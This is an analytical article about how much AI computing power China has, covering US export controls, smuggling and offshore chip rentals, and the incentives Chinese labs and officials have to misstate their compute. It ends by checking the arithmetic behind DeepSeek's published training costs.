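# Why Chinese AI developers and officials understate or overstate their computing power

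## Where does China's AI compute come from, and why is it hard to count?

Chinese AI developers and government officials often speak publicly about how much computing power they have. Some describe a severe shortage, while others say China is catching up with the United States. Foreign governments and analysts pay attention to these statements because the US government has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and judging whether the restrictions work requires an estimate of what China has obtained or built anyway. Such estimates draw on company accounts, customs data and news reports, and on the public statements where those records are lacking.

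### What the chips do, and how analysts add them up

Computing power, or "compute", comes mostly from specialised chips, which developers use for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together to build a model from trillions of words of text. In inference, the finished model answers users. Blablová and Rahman (2025) explain in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that training needs fast links between chips, because a chip waiting for data does nothing useful. Inference on long texts depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its own memory.

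Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written by Aqib Zakaria in April 2026, uses the research group Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, by the H100's. Chinese customers bought about 1,495,000 H20s, a chip Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Each does roughly 15% of an H100's arithmetic, so together they equal about 224,000 H100e. Nvidia's newer B200 counts for about 2.5 H100s, so fewer than 90,000 B200s would match all those H20s.

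The unit has known faults. It rates Nvidia's H20 at 15% of an H100, but Zakaria thinks the H20 arguably beats the H100 at inference because it has generous memory bandwidth. The problem is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Estimates of the computing power supplied by Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, may be too high. Zakaria uses the specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910C to convert 650,000 of the chips into about 499,000 H100e, or 77% of an H100 each. Blablová and Rahman cite a rate of about 60%, which would reduce the total to 390,000 H100e. That rate comes from tests by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, so it depends on a Chinese developer reporting its results accurately.

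### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, limiting chips' arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia slowed the links but kept the arithmetic speed, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 to Chinese customers for about a year. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed limit with one on performance density, roughly a chip's arithmetic speed relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. That stopped sales of both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

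US policy then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department demanded licences for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, Nvidia announced that it would get the licences. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that since January 2026 Washington has also considered applications to sell China the H200; one condition is that American buyers do not lose out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

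This time the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy domestic chips. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so those chips amount to about 600,000 H100e. Analysts might include them when counting all the chips within reach of Chinese buyers, but would leave them out of a count of chips on the mainland.

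Chinese companies could also legally use better chips than they could import by renting them in other countries, which lawyers call remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. On 31 May 2026 BIS extended its licence requirement to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is located. This guidance dealt with companies that buy chips, so a Chinese lab could still rent capacity in someone else's data centre. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, was therefore premature in declaring the offshore loophole closed.

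On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the threshold have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show someone.

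### Four sources of supply

China's compute comes from legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and remote access. Zakaria's April count put the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main public traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
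| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Makers' reports and share prospectuses |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Criminal cases, trade statistics, tenders |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Data-centre operators' filings, site tracking, news reports |

Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain than estimates of legal imports. The top of the range is seven times the bottom for smuggled chips, compared with about 1.4 times for legal imports.

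Legal imports are easy to count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies, and because Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 only for China. Analysts can use the revenue from each of these chips to estimate how many went there. The older A100 is harder to count because Nvidia sold it worldwide before October 2022.

Sales of Chinese-made chips are also fairly well documented, because several of the smaller makers have listed their shares or plan to, and a prospectus has to give investors some account of sales. But Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the domestic total in Zakaria's count, and outsiders disagree widely about its output. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives an expected 1.6 million Huawei chips for 2026. Wing VC thinks a shortage of advanced memory limits China to between 250,000 and 300,000 packages of the 910C class. The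 two sources may be counting different things, but the gap seems too large for that to explain all of it. The label "Chinese-made" is also imprecise. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million of the processor dies in Huawei's 910B chips and shipped them to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began.

Smugglers don't report the chips they bring into China, so the evidence comes from records kept for other purposes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese local governments and state-owned companies have also published plans and tenders that name the Nvidia models they want, including the restricted H100 and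 H200. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion*, which relays a Reuters investigation, describes a computing centre in Gansu province meant to hold about 3,072 Nvidia processors. These documents are good evidence of what the buyers wanted, but only weak evidence of what they own, because they don't establish that the chips ever arrived.

Estimates based on such scant evidence are fragile. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think-tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a 90% range from about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, Zakaria ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, and got a median of 240,000 H100e. After news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, he added that case to the simulation and the median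 rose by 30%, to 312,000.

Remote access is the hardest source to count, partly because for years it broke no rule that would have generated records. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Chinese companies typically sign leases with non-Chinese owners of data centres in Singapore or Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology groups, have trained their newest models this way. Nvidia's accounts record a sale to another buyer, and customs data show the chips in Malaysia. Only the lease, which is private, connects them to China.

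Some of this rented compute can still be traced. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants, earns 69% of its revenue from one unnamed company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which seems a safe guess. But when Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would tell him. Rentals inside the United States are even harder to trace. Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks they probably happen, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on American soil. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the outer limits of the rented total at 670,000 and 9 million H100e. It favours the low end, on the assumption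 that press reports have caught most of the large deals.

### Why the published shares differ

IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to remote access and a further fifth to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that overseas data centres supply roughly 30%. ChinaTalk put that share at more than a third in April 2026 and about a fifth in November.

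These estimates mostly give similar amounts of rented compute but different totals. Zakaria's April figure for rented compute was about 1 million H100e, IFP's figure for the end of 2026 is also about 1 million, and ChinaTalk's November figure is about 1.2 million. The total was 2.8 million in April and is 4.6 million in IFP's study. It would be about 6 million if ChinaTalk's November figures for rented compute and its share of the total are both right. Part of that growth is real, since Chinese firms kept acquiring chips all year, and part comes from ChinaTalk's switch to a new model.

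The Straits Times gives no total for Hutong's 30%, so the cause of that difference is harder to identify. Much of it could come from how smuggled chips are counted. If IFP left them out of its total, the million H100e it counts as rented would rise from about 22% of the supply to 27%. Leaving them out is common, and Epoch AI does so in its data on who owns the world's AI chips. IFP's estimate that smuggled chips make up a fifth of the supply is also less certain than it looks. In earlier work, the think-tank simply assumed that smugglers would take 4% of planned American chip output in 2026, or 276,000 chips, as Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's separate study of smuggling gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e up to the end of 2025.

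Which hardware to count also depends on the purpose of the estimate. Training a leading model takes a large cluster, and much of China's domestic hardware sits in small ones. When ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, remote access rises from a fifth of the supply to a third. Epoch AI estimates from customs-based data that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China. It assigns chips to the country where they are located, so a rack that ByteDance rents in Johor counts as Malaysian.

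### Where the records stop

Even perfect shipping records would not establish how much compute a particular Chinese lab has. They could show that a chip reached a buyer, but not which model it trained, how long it ran, or whether it still works. Another approach is to estimate how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. Nick Corvino did this in ChinaTalk's companion article and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The match is encouraging, although Corvino calls his method the less precise of the two. His estimate also depends on how large the models are and how heavily people use them, which developers know far better than any outsider.

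For the two least visible sources, the missing information would have to come mostly from the chips' users and the firms that rent chips to them, and they seldom volunteer it. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei did not answer the Financial Times's questions about offshore training. When one of these companies does disclose something, in a technical paper or on a call with investors about a chip shortage, analysts have little to check the statement against but may still use it in their next estimate.

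## Who gains from understating compute, and who from overstating it?

A Chinese lab's public statements about its hardware reach US officials, Chinese officials, investors and competitors alike. A high figure may reassure investors but bring sanctions, while a low one may keep sanctions away but put off job applicants. A speaker's incentives suggest whether an error is more likely to be an overstatement or an understatement, although in some cases even that is unclear, and they don't settle whether the statement is true.

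### What each audience can give or take away

Most claims about Chinese compute come from four groups: labs that train models, chipmakers such as Huawei, local governments that build computing centres, and central government officials. The table shows the message that would best suit each group for each audience if no other audience were listening. Documented cases support parts of the entries for Washington and investors. The rest are inferences from what each audience controls.

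| Audience | Lab | Chipmaker | Local government | Central official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Silence or a low figure, to avoid sanctions | Low to avoid new limits, high to make limits look useless | Silence, to protect its suppliers | High, to make controls look useless |
| Beijing | Low when asking for help, high if the chips are Chinese | High, to win subsidies and orders | High, to show that its projects worked | High for results, low when asking for money |
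| Investors and stock exchanges | High, unless costs worry them | High, to promise sales | High, to fund its centres | High, to support the sector |
| Customers | High, to promise reliable service | High, to promise delivery | High, to fill its centres | High, to help exports |
| Recruits | High, in private | High, in private | High, to draw firms and staff | Little at stake |
| Chip suppliers | Large orders, in private | Large orders, in private | Silence about restricted chips | High, to make foreign chips look dispensable |
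| Rivals | Silence, to hide its plans | High, to discourage competitors | High, to outdo other regions | High, for national prestige |

Labs have reason to understate their compute because the US government has the most power to hurt them. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that suppliers can't send US-controlled goods to without a licence. To add an organisation, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A lab that published a count of its restricted chips would give the department such facts. Local governments that name restricted chips in their tenders expose their suppliers and get nothing from the US government in return. Chipmakers and central officials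 gain more from a high figure, because it supports the argument that export controls only speed up the growth of China's own industry.

US officials added Zhipu, a Beijing lab, to the Entity List in January 2025, alleging that it was working with China's military. The case was not about a compute disclosure, but it shows how a listing can harm a company and how a company talks about one. In a statement that Geopolitechs (2025) reproduces, Zhipu said that it had all the core technology for large models and that the listing would not materially affect its business. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* reports that the listing did limit its access to some US technology and suppliers. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) also predicted damage to business confidence. Zhipu's customers and future shareholders were also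 reading the statement, so a company in its position would want to sound self-sufficient whether or not it was.

A low compute figure helps a lab that is asking Beijing for subsidised computing time or permission to import Nvidia chips. A lab can also win political favour with a high figure, provided it credits Chinese chips. If most of its hardware is foreign, it is safer saying nothing, because the government wants companies to buy domestic chips. Low figures hurt Chinese chipmakers by strengthening their customers' case for importing, but a chipmaker that overstates its output may have to fill the resulting orders. A local government that spent public money on a computing centre can present high capacity as a success, but would rather say nothing if the machines sit idle.

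Investors have rewarded companies that promise to replace Nvidia. Shares in two Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, rose 425% and 693% on their first days of trading in Shanghai in December 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. Gains of that size give a chipmaker a strong reason to sound capable, although buyers weren't responding to any single claim about output. AI labs have more mixed incentives. Zhou reports in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong as AI firms seek fresh funding* that Zhipu's losses widened as its spending on research and computing power surged. Shareholders in a company like that may welcome more compute but dislike the expense, so a low figure can make the company seem careful with money. Stock exchanges also limit what a company can leave out, because a prospectus has to describe the business and its risks, and a false one can lead to penalties.

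Customers mostly care whether the service works. A high figure suggests to them that a lab can handle their requests at busy times, or that a chipmaker can deliver on schedule. A lab can use a low figure to excuse slow service and price rises, but it may lose customers. If a company's product is already fast and cheap, it loses very little by not publishing a figure.

AI researchers need chips for experiments, so recruits are likely to prefer a lab with plenty. But a lab can tell an applicant in an interview what it would never publish, so public silence does little harm in recruiting too. The risk is that someone will repeat what the lab said in private.

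Chip suppliers also get most of their information in private. A buyer planning a large order may get better prices and earlier delivery. If the order includes restricted chips, both sides have reason to keep the final user's name out of the paperwork. Central officials can cite a high figure for Chinese chips when bargaining with foreign suppliers, to argue that China will buy their products on good terms but doesn't need them.

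A Chinese lab's rivals include other Chinese labs as well as American ones. A high compute figure may discourage a competitor or provoke it into spending more. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes how states deliberately provoke such spending by revealing part of a weapon, so that an adversary will spend money countering a threat it doesn't fully understand. A low figure may make competitors complacent. A lab planning a large new model keeps more options open by giving no figure than by giving a high or low one.

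### How much a costless statement can convey

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker faces no penalty for its being false. Most interviews and conference speeches come close to this. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that listeners should not always ignore such talk when the speaker's interests differ from theirs.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender knows a number that a receiver doesn't. The receiver hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects both of them. They want somewhat different actions, and the receiver knows it. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which range the number falls into. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

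Suppose Washington knows only that a lab has between 0 and 100,000 H100e, with every figure equally likely. The lab wants Washington's estimate to be 10,000 below the truth, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between Washington's estimate and the one that side wants. Exact reports wouldn't be credible, because if Washington believed them, the lab would subtract 10,000 from its figure. But the lab can credibly report whether it has more or less than 70,000. Washington then estimates the middle of the reported range, which is 35,000 or 85,000. A lab with exactly 70,000 wants an estimate of 60,000, which is equally far from both. Labs with less than 70,000 prefer the lower estimate and labs with more prefer the higher one, so neither has a reason to lie.

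If the lab wanted outsiders to underestimate its stock by only 5,000 chips, it could credibly say which of three ranges the true number falls in. If it wanted them to underestimate by 25,000 or more, nothing it said would be informative. So a vague claim such as "we are short of chips" may be about as informative as an unverified claim can be, and an exact figure without evidence deserves no more trust. The same lab could be more informative to its customers than to Washington, because it has more interests in common with its customers.

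A speaker who needs to convey more than this can use a costly signal, which is an act too expensive or risky for a bluffer to copy. A lab that turned away paying customers for months would give better evidence of a shortage than an executive who complained about one. Serving a huge number of users quickly would be evidence of ample compute, since a lab without the chips couldn't do it. Many speakers use both talk and costly signals. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) models a sender who can talk freely but also sends a second message that is costly to falsify. A company that gives interviews and files a prospectus is in roughly that position.

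### What silence gives away

Labs can also say nothing, but a well-known result in economics suggests that this shouldn't help them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't lie about them, perhaps because buyers can check. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

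Suppose ten labs have 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000 H100e, and all are courting investors who like compute and can audit any published figure. If every lab stays silent, investors assume each has the average, 55,000, so the lab with 100,000 would do better to publish. Once it does, the average of the remaining nine falls to 50,000, which gives the lab with 90,000 a stronger reason to publish. This continues until only the lab with 10,000 is silent, and investors can then infer how much compute it has.

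Chinese labs publish very little about their chips, so at least one of this argument's assumptions must fail for them. Milgrom assumes that disclosure itself carries no penalty and that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Neither assumption holds here, because publishing a figure for smuggled chips could bring sanctions, and an outsider who sees no figure can't tell whether a lab has none or is hiding them.

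A lab can roughly estimate the cost of that danger. Suppose sanctions would cost it 100 units of value. If it stays silent about its hardware, it faces a 5% chance of sanctions, for an expected loss of 5. Disclosing the hardware raises the chance to 30% and the expected loss to 30. Disclosure therefore adds 25 to the expected loss, and makes sense only if it brings in more than that from investors, customers and everyone else.

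How much a lab gains from silence depends on what disclosure would reveal. For a lab that bought all its chips legally, disclosure might raise the chance of sanctions only from 5% to 8%, so silence would reduce the risk by just 3 percentage points. A company already on the Entity List may also have less to lose, because Washington has already imposed much of the penalty. If this reasoning is right, sanctioned companies and labs that bought their chips legally should be more open than labs with something to hide that have so far escaped notice.

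Investors can still learn something from a lab's silence when disclosure is costly. Suppose the values investors would place on labs' compute, if they knew how much each had, are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs each lab 25. Labs whose compute is worth more than 50 publish. The others stay silent, and investors value their compute at 25, the average for that group. The cutoff is 50 because a lab at that value gets 25 either way. If disclosure costs 50 instead, no lab gains by publishing, and investors learn nothing from silence.

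Even this example probably overstates how strongly silence suggests that a lab has little compute, because it gives every lab the same cost of disclosure. In practice, the lab with the most unexplained Nvidia hardware would risk the most by publishing. Investors would see a small stock as bad news, while BIS would object to a large stock with no legal explanation. A silent lab might be hiding either one. Milgrom's conclusion therefore doesn't justify filling the gap with a low number, because his assumptions don't hold here.

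Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better. This resembles a technical paper that describes one training run in detail but leaves out the lab's total stock of chips. Every number may be accurate, but the lab chose which ones to include.

### Hiding strength and showing it

The examples so far assume the speaker wants to look weak to Washington. An official who hopes Washington will abandon the controls might prefer to look strong. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) studies an actor with both motives.

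In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand, and the two sides fight if the other rejects it. Before the fight, the side that received the demand can arm itself further at a cost. A strong actor wants to look strong during bargaining so that it can demand more. But if fighting follows anyway, it would rather face an opponent who thought it was weak and didn't prepare. Slantchev shows that a strong actor will sometimes demand only as much as a weak one would, giving up part of what it could have won so that its opponent is unprepared if they fight. An actor's failure to show strength is therefore poor evidence that it is weak.

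Slantchev's main example is the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950. In late November, American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops, but more than 300,000 had secretly crossed into North Korea. Those troops shattered the American-led offensive that began on 24 November. By hiding its army, China also gave up the chance to scare the Americans into stopping earlier.

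For compute, the closest equivalent of arming is tightening export controls. The second side in the model arms when its estimate of the chance that the other side is strong exceeds

(k − w) / (s − w),

where k is the cost of arming, w is its benefit against a weak opponent and s is its benefit against a strong one. Say that tighter controls would cost the United States 10 in lost sales and diplomatic trouble, and would be worth 5 if Chinese labs are weak and 25 if they are strong. The threshold is then 5/20, or 25%. If Washington starts out thinking that the chances are even, Slantchev's formula has the strong side feigning weakness a third of the time.

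If the value of tightening against strong labs rises from 25 to 45, Washington's threshold for tightening falls to 12.5% and the strong side feigns weakness only one time in seven, even though it has more to gain from fooling Washington. Washington has so much to lose from being fooled that it tightens on slight suspicion, so the strong side has less room to pretend convincingly. The model fits compute imperfectly, since the United States can tighten its controls at any time without waiting for a negotiation to fail. It still gives a reason to doubt that claims of weakness become more common as the stakes rise.

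Slantchev explains why a strong actor might hide, but says less about which strengths it would hide. In *Conceal or Reveal*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) take up that question for secret military capabilities. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could replace with something similar and that its adversary would struggle to counter. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviet Union could respond by building quieter ones. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), a spy ring later gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. The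 interception method wasn't unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive and slow to change its communications.

By the same reasoning, we would expect Chinese developers and officials to talk often about Huawei's chips and efficient algorithms, but very little about leases and middlemen. Washington can cut off a rented cluster in Malaysia with a new rule, and it can prosecute smugglers once it identifies them, so there is reason to conceal both. It can do less about chips that Huawei already makes in China, although it could still restrict foreign memory and machinery, and it can do almost nothing about a clever training method. Several large Chinese companies refused to discuss offshore training with the Financial Times, which is consistent with this expectation, but companies refuse to comment for many reasons.

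### Soviet bombers and missiles

The Soviet Union's boasts in the 1950s are a well-documented case of overstatement. At a Moscow air display in 1955, ten Bison heavy bombers appear to have flown past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that Western observers counted at least 20 aircraft, allowed for others under repair or elsewhere, and assumed a total of up to 40. US analysts overestimated Soviet bomber production for the next two years. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total.

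The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also bragged that his factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Some of his claims were more careful than they sounded. A CIA (1960) analysis noted that in 1957 he said the Soviet Union had "outstripped" the United States in developing intercontinental missiles, but that he also counted submarine missiles and "other means" when describing its power to strike America.

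In late 1957, the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960, and US Air Force intelligence forecast 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association, though Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number at four. Khrushchev contributed to the error, but the Air Force and Democrats also had reasons to favor high estimates. The Air Force stood to receive more missiles if the Soviet threat seemed large, and Democrats used the supposed gap in the 1960 election. Day describes Air Force analysts insisting that Soviet missiles could be anywhere spy planes had not yet photographed. The Eisenhower administration had photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but publishing them would have revealed how it got them, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

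The boasts brought Khrushchev attention, and probably some caution from his opponents, but they also helped the case for a large American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 launchers for its Minuteman missile. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as defence secretary, McNamara (1967) said that security depended on preparing for the "worst plausible case". A rival who exaggerates makes a worse case plausible. The bluff was also short-lived. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, recalled in an interview with WGBH that he and his colleagues spent 1961 publicising American superiority, partly to impress Khrushchev.

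A missile works as a threat if the other side believes in it, even if it never flies. But a lab that claims chips it doesn't have must still release models, which anyone can test.

### Claiming weakness and strength together

A lab that reports training a strong model on very little hardware projects strength, and if the hardware figure is too low, it also understates its compute. The best-known claim of this kind is DeepSeek's published cost of about $5.6 million for a final training run, the one successful run that produces a released model. Such a claim gives Washington few chips to worry about and suggests to investors and recruits that the lab's staff are exceptional. The lab can also tell Beijing that it would achieve even more with better hardware.

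The United States used a similar combination with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. According to Green and Long, it let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. A Chinese lab can do this with less effort, because outsiders can test its model but can't count its chips. Good test results can make the lab's hardware figure seem more credible to analysts, even though the tests don't measure hardware directly. The figure may also be true, since a lab short of chips has good reason to look for training methods that use less compute.

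The earlier payoff example suggests that a suspiciously low compute figure may reflect a lab's need to impress investors more than its need to hide from Washington. A lab that stays silent already faces only a 5% chance of sanctions, so a false low figure can save it at most 5, and less if Washington doubts it. Fear of sanctions therefore explains why a lab would keep quiet, but it is a weak reason to invent a number. A lab has a much stronger reason if it could gain 20 or 30 by persuading investors that it is unusually efficient.

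Either kind of claim can also hurt the speaker. A complaint about scarce chips may help a lab win support from Beijing, but American supporters of export controls can quote it as evidence that the controls work. If the speaker claims to have plenty of compute, US officials might decide that the controls have failed and that American companies may as well have the sales, which is one argument for letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Or they might look for the route the chips came by and close it, as BIS set out to do with its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad.

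Washington's response to a strong Chinese model probably depends on which chips seem to have produced it. Washington can't easily take back chips made in China, so a strong model credited to Huawei supports the case for giving up on export controls. If the model is credited to rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, officials have a source of compute they can shut down. This creates a motive to misstate the origin of compute as well as its amount. It also means an analyst can't tell from a lab's wish to see the controls lifted whether its figures are likely to be too high or too low.

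## Was DeepSeek's account of its cheap training runs accurate?

DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for about $5.6 million appears accurate for the one training run it describes. The claim is easier to check than most statements about Chinese compute because the company released the model and published the number of chips, the hours they ran and the amount of text they processed. Many readers wrongly took the figure as the cost of DeepSeek's whole research effort, or as proof that the company owned few chips.

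### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Sherwood News thinks DeepSeek bought them before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and estimated the cost at $5.576 million.

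In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek built it from V3's base model, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September, when it published figures in the supplement to a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train an experimental version called R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1.

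| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

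DeepSeek was open about the main limit of the V3 figure. Its report says the figure covers only the model's "official training" and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also seems to exclude the cost of training an early R1-series model, whose answers V3 learned from during post-training, and the report doesn't point this out. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training can hardly include training that model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

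The R1 figure is narrower still because it excludes the base model, which had already cost about $5.57 million to train. Training R1 from scratch would cost about $5.86 million at the same rental price. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had prepared for R1 with experiments on a smaller model, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, but it didn't say how many or for how long. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek's headline figures left out the A100s used in its research, but these chips are no sign of smuggling, since High-Flyer bought them before the US controls began.

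The dollar amounts are less informative than the hours. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 an hour is an assumed rate for converting hours into dollars, not a price it paid. At $4 an hour, the same run would have cost $11.2 million. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost about $41 million at $20,000 each. That price is based on a January 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, that 50,000 chips of this generation cost around $1 billion.

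V3 may also have benefited from computing that other companies paid for. DeepSeek says in the *Nature* supplement that the web pages it used for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such text on purpose. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output without permission. Training on that output could help explain how V3 became so capable, but it wouldn't make the count of GPU-hours wrong.

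### Checking the arithmetic

The published numbers agree with each other. Dividing 2.788 million GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek separately reports that the cluster needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. At that speed, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 55 days, which leaves about two days for the later stages. The R1 figures add up as well. Running 512 chips for 278 hours uses about 142,000 GPU-hours, and creating the data brings the total to 147,000.

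Agreement of this kind is easy to fake, so a better test is whether the chips could have done the work in the time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small parts of which only a few handle any given token. It uses just 37 billion parameters at a time. The total is therefore

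6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Over 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, each H800 would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is roughly 35% of the chip's peak of about 990 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run.

DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Measured against that higher peak, the utilization rate falls to about 17%. Epoch AI made the same calculation in early 2025 and got 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and thought the low utilization made the run look surprisingly expensive.

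The likely reason is the time chips spend exchanging data. V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 specialised experts in every layer that has them, and most of the experts are on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic went over the links between servers, sending tokens to their experts would take more than 11 days by itself. That figure excludes sending the results back and the second pass through the model, in which it learns from its errors. DeepSeek reduced the delay by having chips compute while data was moving and by sending each token to experts that were close together.

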